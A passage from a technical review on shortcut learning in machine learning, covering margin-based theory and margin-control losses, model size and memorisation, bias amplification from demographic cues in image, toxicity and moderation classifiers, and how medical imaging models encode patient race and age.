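Puli and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise. Let w_z be the max-margin solution's weight on the shortcut and w_y its weight on the core feature. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n)

B·w_z > w_y

The shortcut has more influence than the core feature under conditions that include few conflicting examples, enough noise dimensions for the model to memorise them, and a large enough shortcut. Accuracy on new conflicting examples is then at most 50%.

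The theorem's large constants are a weak point. The proof puts C₁ above five million, so with 100 conflicting examples among 1,000, the theorem would apply only to data with billions of dimensions, and the experiment's data had 300. The experiment also had so many conflicting examples that a simple comparison of weight sizes favors the core feature, which needs 1, over the shortcut and noise, which need 1.34. The trained model used a mixture of all three. The theorem therefore proves that a preference for large margins can produce shortcut reliance, but the evidence that this happens at ordinary sizes comes from the experiment.

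The comparison also suggests that more data of the same kind should help, because it adds conflicting examples to memorise while the amount needed to use the core feature stays at 1. Marty and colleagues made the same prediction by treating learning as compression.

Weight decay, the usual remedy for memorisation, penalises large weights but hardly helps in this setting. With 800 dimensions, a very small penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. A shortcut ten times as large as another feature needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so a strong penalty favours the shortcut.

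### Giving every example the same margin

The max-margin solution requires every margin to be at least 1, but lets some be much larger than others. A model that uses only the core feature gives every example exactly the same margin. Puli and colleagues' second theorem shows that in their data the reverse also holds: with fewer dimensions than examples, any linear model whose training margins all equal some positive number b must, with probability 1, have the weights

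w = [0, b, 0, …, 0]

Any use of the shortcut raises the margin of ordinary examples above that of conflicting ones. The noise weights would have to cancel this difference exactly on every example, which is impossible with random noise when there are more examples than weights. With more dimensions than examples, many solutions have equal margins, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This suggests a change to the loss. The logistic loss always rewards a larger margin, so Puli and colleagues proposed "margin control" losses, which fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. They tested four:

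- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed against gradient starvation, adds λ·f(x)² to the logistic loss. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at a margin of about 1.2.
- Marg-log adds a gentler penalty, λ·log(1 + f(x)²).
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it.
- σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before putting it into the logistic loss.

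On the artificial data, linear models trained with these losses reached 100% or nearly 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling, a modified loss, on images of coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. On the test images, the standard network scored 23.7%, the network with spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a network trained on grey images 73.0%. Both colour-trained networks had learned the colour. When the digit was missing, they followed the colour and were right only 9.4% of the time. The standard network was completely certain of these answers, but the network with spectral decoupling was less certain, so a digit's shape could outweigh its colour. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test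 environment to choose every method's settings, so 68.4% is a best case.

Puli and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and a language model on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy. They chose the settings using group labels on a validation set for the number before each slash, and using only the class labels for the number after it.

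| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Marg-log | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss beat standard training on every dataset, though each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard CelebA result varied by 9.4 points. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a rise from 40.35% to 83.24% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell by three points. Puli and colleagues reached almost the same final figure, but their better-tuned standard network started more than 30 points higher.

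Puli and colleagues also offer a reason why tuning helps standard training so much. Their best standard model used a large step size and strong weight decay, and they stopped training it at the thirteenth pass through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 both on images that fitted the shortcut and on those that did not. The large, unstable steps had apparently kept the margins from growing, much as margin control is designed to do. This would explain why Idrissi and colleagues did so well with standard training after a wide search of settings. However, only two of the eight combinations of settings that Puli and colleagues tried took standard training above 60%, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight.

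Pezeshki and colleagues derived spectral decoupling as a way to stop one feature from starving another, while Puli and colleagues explain it by equal margins. The proof of gradient starvation assumes that any two training examples look almost unrelated to the network. In the artificial data, however, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut are very similar, because the shortcut alone adds 100 to their inner product. Spectral decoupling works there anyway, so the starvation theorem cannot explain why. Gradient starvation may still occur in real networks, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks at large margins whatever the data look like.

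### Model size and memorised examples

Memorising takes spare capacity, so one would expect larger models to rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). "Overparameterised" here means well beyond the size needed to fit all the training data. For CelebA they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96, and for Waterbirds a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features. They gave the four groups equal weight in the loss, because standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size.

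Larger models did better on average but worse on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network classified 74.4% of the worst test group correctly, although it did not fit the training data. The overparameterised networks fitted the training data perfectly but classified less than 40% of that group correctly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for a model with only 90 features and 57.6% for the best overparameterised model.

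A small model can use the core feature, so a large one could use it too and memorise the examples it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the large model relies on the shortcut instead because training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose, hypothetically, that a shortcut gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 training examples and a noisy core feature for 800. To fit the whole training set, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise 200.

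They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of them conflicting, in which the core feature was much noisier than the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 45% for large ones. When they removed the shortcut's signal or made half the examples conflicting, large models did best instead. Discarding most of the majority examples in the real datasets had the same effect. This fits the explanation, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise.

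Their theorem concerns a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features. When at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples agree with the shortcut and the shortcut has very little noise, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. A model with no noise features can get less than a quarter of that group wrong. The reason is again the sum of squared weights needed to fit every example, which grows with the number of conflicting examples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the number of all examples if it uses the noisy core feature. Weighting the groups equally does not help the large model, because weighting the examples does not change the max-margin solution once a linear model can fit them all.

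Puli and colleagues reply that overparameterisation is not necessary. Their linear model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, and it still failed. They also derived a version of their theorem for models with fewer weights than examples, but the constants in the proof limit it to datasets in which fewer than one example in a hundred million conflicts with the shortcut. They point out that the core feature is noisy in the theory of Sagawa and colleagues, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. That theory therefore cannot explain why a model relies on a shortcut when the core feature is perfect.

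The two results are closer than this exchange suggests. With 200 dimensions instead of 300, Puli and colleagues' model still gave the shortcut some weight, yet its test accuracy was 100%. Their theorem also requires the number of dimensions to grow with the number of conflicting examples. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model has enough capacity to memorise the conflicting examples, which can be a small fraction of the data. CelebA, for example, has 1,387 blond men, and a ResNet-50 has millions of parameters with which to memorise them.

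*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives direct evidence of memorisation in deep networks. It used the size of weights and gradients to find the neurons that matter most for examples in the smallest groups. A small set of neurons strongly affected accuracy on those examples during training but had little effect on the majority. One would expect this if a network handles most images with general features and the rest with special adjustments that fail on new images.

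### Whether margins are the whole cause

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) agree that networks learn shortcuts faster and that shortcuts keep a large influence after training, but they dispute that the preference for large margins is the only major cause.

One analysis covers linear networks trained on data that form clusters. The large clusters contain examples that fit the shortcut, and the small ones contain examples that conflict with it. The neural tangent kernel splits the network's output into directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. The error in a direction shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is the training time. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

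For the end of training, they assumed the squared error as the loss. If the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k·‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k·‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its centre, and σ² the average spread within clusters. Take two clusters that each hold 45% of the examples and two that each hold 5%, all with centres at a distance of 1. When σ² = 1, the weight is 0.31 for a large cluster and 0.05 for a small one, a ratio of 6.5. When σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With no spread at all they are equal. The shortcut thus keeps its advantage only because examples within a cluster differ from one another.

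Squared error penalises margins that are too large as well as too small, so the shortcut's advantage under squared-error training cannot come from maximising margins. Lim and colleagues also proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the proportions of the weights approach those from squared-error training, so even very strict margin control would leave the shortcut with an advantage.

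This does not contradict the equal-margin theorem, which assumes that the core feature equals the label exactly and that there are fewer dimensions than examples. Under those assumptions, a model can give every example the same margin. No linear model can do this for the clusters, because their core feature varies from one example to the next. Real images are more like the clusters in this respect, so margin control should reduce reliance on shortcuts without removing it. The worst-group accuracies of 68% to 83% in Puli and colleagues' group-tuned results are consistent with this.

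Lim and colleagues' image experiments add less than their theory. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CelebA and compared its predictions with the true labels and with a "shortcut label", which counted only blond women as blond. The predictions matched the shortcut label about 95.3% of the time and the true label about 95.1%, whether the network was trained with the logistic loss, the squared error or spectral decoupling. The two labels differ only for blond men, and they had defined the shortcut label by looking at how a trained network classified most of those men. The comparison does show that spectral decoupling left more than half of the blond men misclassified, a much worse result than in the other two studies, which used a version of the penalty with separate settings for each class and tuned them carefully.

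Another of their experiments shows that a network's initial weights also affect how much it relies on a shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on a dataset where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the colour. With the same data and loss, one already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal's appearance.

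### What the proofs take for granted

All of these theorems describe linear models, or networks so wide that they behave like linear ones. In a linear model, the shortcut and the core feature are separate inputs, each with its own weight, whereas an image network has to construct both from pixels. Puli and colleagues found the same failure in a two-layer network, which stayed under 40% accuracy on the test data after 40,000 passes but reached 100% with margin control. The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar covers a nonlinear network, but only when conflicting examples are vanishingly rare. They note that popular repair methods depend on unproven assumptions about what a network has learned. One such method is based on the assumption that the network has learned the core feature but doesn't use it, which is the opposite of complete gradient starvation.

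The assumption that the core feature predicts the label perfectly is also an idealisation. Puli and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with equal numbers in all four groups, so that gender was no longer a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was still only 89%, and some of the errors were mislabelled images. When the core feature doesn't fully determine the label, a shortcut can add useful information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and error on ordinary test data, so removing that reliance can make a model less accurate on the population it was trained on.

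Finally, the proofs specify which feature is the shortcut. Margin control does not need this information during training, but it still helps when choosing the settings. On CelebA, marg-log's worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with group labels for choosing settings and 74.2% without them. A dataset may also contain shortcuts that researchers did not have in mind. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch, it first labelled every image "land bird", because most training images showed land birds, and only later began to use the background.

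## Demographic cues as shortcuts in image and text classifiers

When a classifier uses a sign of someone's gender or a way of speaking as a shortcut, the examples that conflict with the shortcut are people who are unusual for their group. The classifier's errors therefore fall on them.

### From a link in the data to unequal errors

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the person in a photograph is cooking. The data contain 1,000 women, 660 of whom are cooking, and 1,000 men, 340 of whom are. In 80% of the pictures of each kind, the pans and the stove are enough to tell whether the person is cooking. The other 20% are too dark or too tightly cropped to tell from the scene.

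Suppose the network can always tell women from men, and its score is the logarithm of the odds that the person is cooking. Seeing a woman adds log(660/340) = 0.66 to the score, and seeing a man subtracts 0.66. In a clear picture, the scene contributes far more than 0.66 either way, so gender doesn't change the answer, but in an unclear picture the scene contributes nothing and gender alone decides it.

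| | Pictures | Unclear pictures | Answer when unclear | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 660 | 132 | Cooking | 0 |
| Women not cooking | 340 | 68 | Cooking | 68 |
| Men cooking | 340 | 68 | Not cooking | 68 |
| Men not cooking | 660 | 132 | Not cooking | 0 |

The network misclassifies 20% of the women who aren't cooking and 20% of the men who are, and makes no other errors. Standard training favors this network because it makes 136 errors, while one that ignored gender and guessed in the unclear pictures would make about 200, spread evenly over all four rows. Its accuracy is 93.2% for both women and men, so a comparison of overall accuracy would miss the problem.

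The evidence of cooking in real pictures varies in strength. Weak evidence worth 0.5 would give a woman a score of 1.16 and a man a score of −0.16, so the classifier would give opposite answers for the same scene.

The network also shows bias amplification, meaning that the link between group and label is stronger in its predictions than in the data. Women make up 66% of the people cooking in the data, but 72.8% of those the network labels as cooking (728 women and 272 men). Here, the amplification comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels. The network gives each of the 200 women in unclear pictures a 66% chance of cooking, which adds up to the correct total of 132, but then labels all 200 as cooking.

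### Measuring bias amplification

Cooking was also the main example in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), an early study of amplification in image recognition. It defined a bias score for each activity, where c counts the images:

b(activity, woman) = c(activity, woman) / (c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man))

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on part of a collection of about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities and tested it on other photographs from the collection. For each photograph, the model predicted the activity and who was doing it. Women were 66% of the cooks in the training images and 84% of the cooks in the model's predictions. For "serving", the women's share rose from 60% to 88%. The model amplified the gender imbalance in fewer than half of the activities, but the average amplification across all activities was 5.0 percentage points, and 7.2 points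 for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70%. A similar model that recognised objects in a second collection amplified the links between objects and gender by 3.6 points on average.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identified two flaws in this measure. First, it mixes different kinds of amplification. The share of women among predicted cooks can rise because the model mislabels women as cooks or because it mislabels male cooks as women. Second, it ignores how common each group is. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, an activity whose participants are 60% men counts as biased towards men, even though men are underrepresented in it relative to the dataset.

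Their own measure scores the two directions separately. For the effect of group on label, it compares how often the model assigns a label to each group with how often that group really has the label. A difference is positive if it strengthens the existing link and negative if it weakens it, and the measure averages these differences over all groups and labels. In the invented example every difference is 6.8 points, so the amplification is +6.8 points. The network that guesses in unclear pictures would score −3.2. A score of zero means only that the model has copied the link in the data, and that link may itself be unfair.

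### What makes a network amplify

Zhao and colleagues could not vary the link between gender and cooking in their photographs, so they could not test what makes amplification stronger or weaker. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created a link they could control. They used the standard small-image datasets Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and objects. They randomly labeled half of the original classes positive and half negative, then trained networks to tell the two apart.

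Hall and colleagues created two groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has no inherent connection to what an image shows, and it is easy to recognise. A network trained to detect it was right on 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images. They inverted positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at a rate of ½ + ε, where ε, a number between 0 and ½, set the strength of the link between inversion and the label. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion alone predicted the label 80% of the time. They used Wang and Russakovsky's measure and averaged most results over 20 random divisions of the classes.

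There was no amplification without a link between group and label, and it generally grew with ε until the link was nearly complete. On Fashion MNIST, amplification returned to zero at ε = ½ because the group already determines the label there, so no further amplification is possible.

Hall and colleagues then varied the weight decay and capacity of networks trained on CIFAR-100, using 8 to 110 layers and 4 to 64 channels. Amplification was lowest at medium capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that small networks can extract only easy features and so depend on inversion, whereas large ones extract both features and use inversion to become more confident, which lowers the loss. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network amplified more than those of medium capacity. The weight decay that gave the least amplification, 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, was also higher than the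 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ that gave the best accuracy.

This differs from the CelebA result of Sagawa and colleagues, whose narrowest network did best on the worst group. The studies measured different things, but their tasks may also explain the difference. Even a very narrow network can learn to recognise blond hair, whereas a random half of the CIFAR-100 classes shares no simple visual feature.

Once the training set was large enough, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks overfitted to accidental patterns and never learned the planted link.

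With ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, amplification was strongest early in training and declined as accuracy improved, though it rose slightly each time Hall and colleagues reduced the step size. The networks quickly became accurate on images whose inversion matched their label, while accuracy on conflicting images started very low and climbed slowly. The two-parameter model of gradient descent also learns the shortcut first and the core feature later.

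To test whether the ease of recognising the group was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles of group and class. The network now classified images as inverted or not, and the objects in them defined the groups. Early in training, the link between group and class was weaker in the predictions than in the data, but most of this difference disappeared later.

A last experiment varied the difficulty gradually. Each image was a blend of two CIFAR-10 pictures, one showing the class and the other the group:

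image = η · (group picture) + (1 − η) · (class picture)

At low η, when the class was easier to see than the group, the networks weakened the link between them. Amplification began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at larger values. Since η changes only visibility, not the strength of the link, this is good evidence that amplification depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class.

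The groups were artificial, and every task had only two classes and two groups. Still, the result suggests that face classifiers may use gender and ethnicity as shortcuts. Networks recognise gender in CelebA more reliably than almost any other attribute, and in the UTKFace cue experiment they relied on ethnicity and gender more than on age. A developer can rarely change how hard the class or the group is to recognise. Even measuring how hard the group is to recognise may require a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, which many developers would rather not build.

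### Identity words and dialect in toxicity detection

Text classifiers for detecting abuse have made the same kind of error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People had labelled a comment "toxic" if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

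The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, about 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 12% for "white" and 6% for "heterosexual". The labels may all have been right, but people had often used "gay" and "queer" as insults, so treating these words as signs of abuse reduced the average loss.

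To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into fixed sentences, some harmless ("I am ___") and some abusive ("I hate all ___"). This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, in which every term appeared in the same contexts. The false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier labeled as toxic, varied widely between terms.

The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected terms, which brought the share of toxic examples for those terms into line with the rest of the data. The differences in false positive rates shrank by 29%, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding 4,620 random passages instead made the differences slightly larger. The comparison shows that the link between these terms and toxicity in the data caused part of the bias. The remaining differences may come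 from links that the new passages did not remove.

A more direct test changes only one word in a sentence. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe toxicity classifiers that labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

Dialect is harder to isolate. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in "white-aligned" English. Tweets that were probably in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).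 They then trained a classifier on each set. In the table, a false label is one the classifier gave to a tweet that human annotators had labelled differently.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set: false "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller set: false "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Smaller set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger set: false "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
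| Larger set: false "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Larger set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

On the smaller set, the classifier was more accurate for African American English even though it called nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive. This is possible only if such tweets were rare. Given the error rate of 5.7%, at most 12% of the tweets in African American English could have had a label other than "offensive". As with men in CelebA, a classifier can be accurate for a group because the shortcut gives the right answer for most of its members.

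The classifier behaved similarly on tweets from people who had stated their own race. On average, it gave tweets by African American users a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. Sap and colleagues assumed that the two groups' tweets were equally toxic on average, and acknowledged that they had not tested this.

The labels may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues asked paid annotators to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some annotators the likely dialect or asked them to consider the author's likely race. Tweets in African American English received an average rating of 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether the tweet could offend anyone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a later finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African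 American English as toxic.

Dialect therefore differs from the word "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' data. A classifier could reproduce biased labels perfectly and still treat Black writers unfairly, and test data with the same biased labels would not reveal the problem. The 46.3% figure may be too low, because it leaves out harmless tweets that annotators wrongly labeled offensive.

### Pretrained vision-language models

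All of these classifiers learned from labelled datasets. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, and can then classify images without further training. The model converts a photograph and descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" into lists of numbers, and chooses the description whose list is most similar to the photograph's. It does not need to train on CelebA's labels, in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

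*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models on the blond-hair task in this way. The best reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, far above the 41% to 47% of ordinary networks trained on CelebA and about equal to the 89% that Puli and colleagues got by training on equal numbers of all four groups. Large-scale pretraining can remove most of the problem for this task.

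Models trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of 5 billion image-caption pairs, had an average worst-group accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 70.6% for those trained on OpenAI's original 400 million pairs. Models with more parameters did better overall, but when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons. The larger model had higher accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, in 25 of the 26.

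Low worst-group accuracy in this study does not always indicate a gender shortcut. Models trained on the smallest collection, with 13 million images, probably recognised hair colour poorly in everyone. They recognised only 3.8% of ImageNet images but averaged 44.4% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, slightly more than the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues.

Models that resist one shortcut also do not necessarily resist several at once. Sarridis and colleagues used a second test, in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues to the type of a car. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (83.0% and 83.1%) scored 31.2% and 86.4% on the test's worst group. The test involves no demographic groups, but a face also carries several cues at once. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

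Language supervision may help reduce reliance on shortcuts. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a version of CelebA in which all of the women and none of the men in the training images were blond. Conventional networks focused on hair colour. Adding language guidance during training improved classification by 22% for blond men and 70% for non-blond women.

Models that write text can also pick up a bias from examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models on photographs of people at work. The models had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher on women than on men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher on men. Xiang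 and colleagues found a smaller effect in image captions and none when models answered questions about the images. The pronoun task differs somewhat from using gender to predict hair colour, because gender is part of the answer. But the results show that balanced pretraining data would not be enough to prevent bias if the prompt can introduce its own imbalance.

### Language models as moderators

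The evidence of improvement is weaker for text classifiers. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier built on a pretrained language model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

The bias can also enter chatbot training through the reward models that score answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores with human preferences. The models were on average 4% less accurate for texts in African American Language, and often scored texts in mainstream white English higher. They also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language.

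Larger language models can use more context, but this may change the shortcut instead of removing it. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that more advanced models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, called fewer harmless statements toxic, but their remaining mistakes were more concentrated in particular topics. Adding a topic cue before a statement measurably changed the rate of these mistakes, so the models were using topic in their decisions and not only reacting to offensive words.

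Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have adopted for themselves. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs directed at Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. Over all three slurs, agreement with the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every model scored below zero, and the best scored 0.04.

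WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but it was designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots. For another system, ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy in the prompt to allow reclaimed language. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the improvement came from lower estimates for both kinds of post.

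Since every post contained a slur, a model that relied only on the word could not tell the two uses apart, and its agreement would be near chance. A model that used the context incorrectly could get the same result. The models are also no longer current (GPT-4o, the best known, dates from 2024), so newer ones may do better.

Pretraining has greatly reduced how much the best vision-language models rely on gender to classify hair colour, but pretrained text classifiers and reward models still treat dialects unequally. Language models used as moderators seem to have shifted partly from relying on individual words to relying on topics.

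### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Accuracy gaps in deployed systems are easier to find than to explain. Bell and Sagun cite an audit of commercial image-recognition systems that were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for any other group. Such a gap may come from a shortcut, from the group's small share of the training images, or from the group being harder for the model to classify. Similarly, the reward models behind the 4% difference that Mire and colleagues found may have learned to treat the dialect as a sign of a bad answer, or they may have seen too little of it to judge answers well.

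To show that a shortcut is responsible, researchers have to change the training data or the input and check whether the errors change too. Hall and colleagues varied the link between the demographic cue and the label in the training data, and Dixon and colleagues weakened it by adding text. Outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can change its input, as Garg and colleagues did by swapping "gay" and "straight". This works well for a single word, but rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its tone, and editing a face to change its apparent gender can also alter the hair, make-up and lighting.

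## Testing in medical imaging whether shortcuts cause unfairness

Testing whether a shortcut causes unequal errors is especially hard in medical imaging. A network can often infer a patient's age, sex or race from a scan and use any of them as a shortcut. But age and sex also affect the risk of many diseases, so using them is not always a mistake. For example, breast cancer is more common in women, and glaucoma becomes much more common with age.

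### Reading race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe they cannot recognise a patient's race in a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on images from other hospitals.

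Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image, and they did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Developers therefore cannot easily remove information about race by cropping or blurring X-rays.

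A network can use a demographic shortcut only if it can recognise the group, which is harder in some kinds of image than in others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart at several hospitals, but predicted race much less well. The predictions of race seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) measured how well networks could tell two groups apart in eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, and the AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.986.

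### Encoding is not use

Researchers usually test whether a disease classifier encodes race by freezing the network and replacing its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. If the new layer can predict race, the network's internal features contain information about race, but the original last layer may not have used that information.

A disease classifier can encode a patient's sex without using it. Suppose the last layer receives only two numbers, p and q, and the disease score is p + q. If p − q is positive for women and negative for men, a new last layer could predict sex perfectly from the same two numbers. But adding 1 to p and subtracting 1 from q changes p − q by 2 and leaves the disease score unchanged. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes this situation and concludes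 that a model must encode a characteristic to use it, but may encode it without using it.

Glocker and colleagues also showed that a difference in error rates can come from the test patients rather than the model. Their network was used to identify scans with "no finding" (no sign of disease) in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They set its threshold so that it wrongly cleared 20% of the scans that showed disease. For Black patients the rate was 23%. Black patients in CheXpert were also several years younger on average than the others, and their rates of disease were different. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test scans to equalise age and disease rates, the error rate was 20% for every racial group.

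Resampling did not, however, narrow the gap between Black and white patients for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. Also, if a network treats older patients as sicker, resampling to equalise the ages of two racial groups will hide the effect on race without removing the network's reliance on age.

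### Varying how much age a model encodes

A more direct test is to change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age and race. Because age can be a legitimate clue, they defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. They left it to the user to decide what "considerably" means, so the same use of age could count as a shortcut for one user and not for another. This definition is looser than asking whether a feature fails on data where it is no longer linked to the label.

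Their main experiment trained networks to detect effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They gave each network a second output layer, or head, which predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. The two heads shared all the earlier layers, whose parameters θ changed at each step according to

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + λ·∇L_age)

where η is the step size and L_disease and L_age are the losses of the two heads. When λ is positive, training pushes the shared layers to keep information about age. When λ is negative, it pushes them to discard it, a technique called gradient reversal. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary disease classifier.

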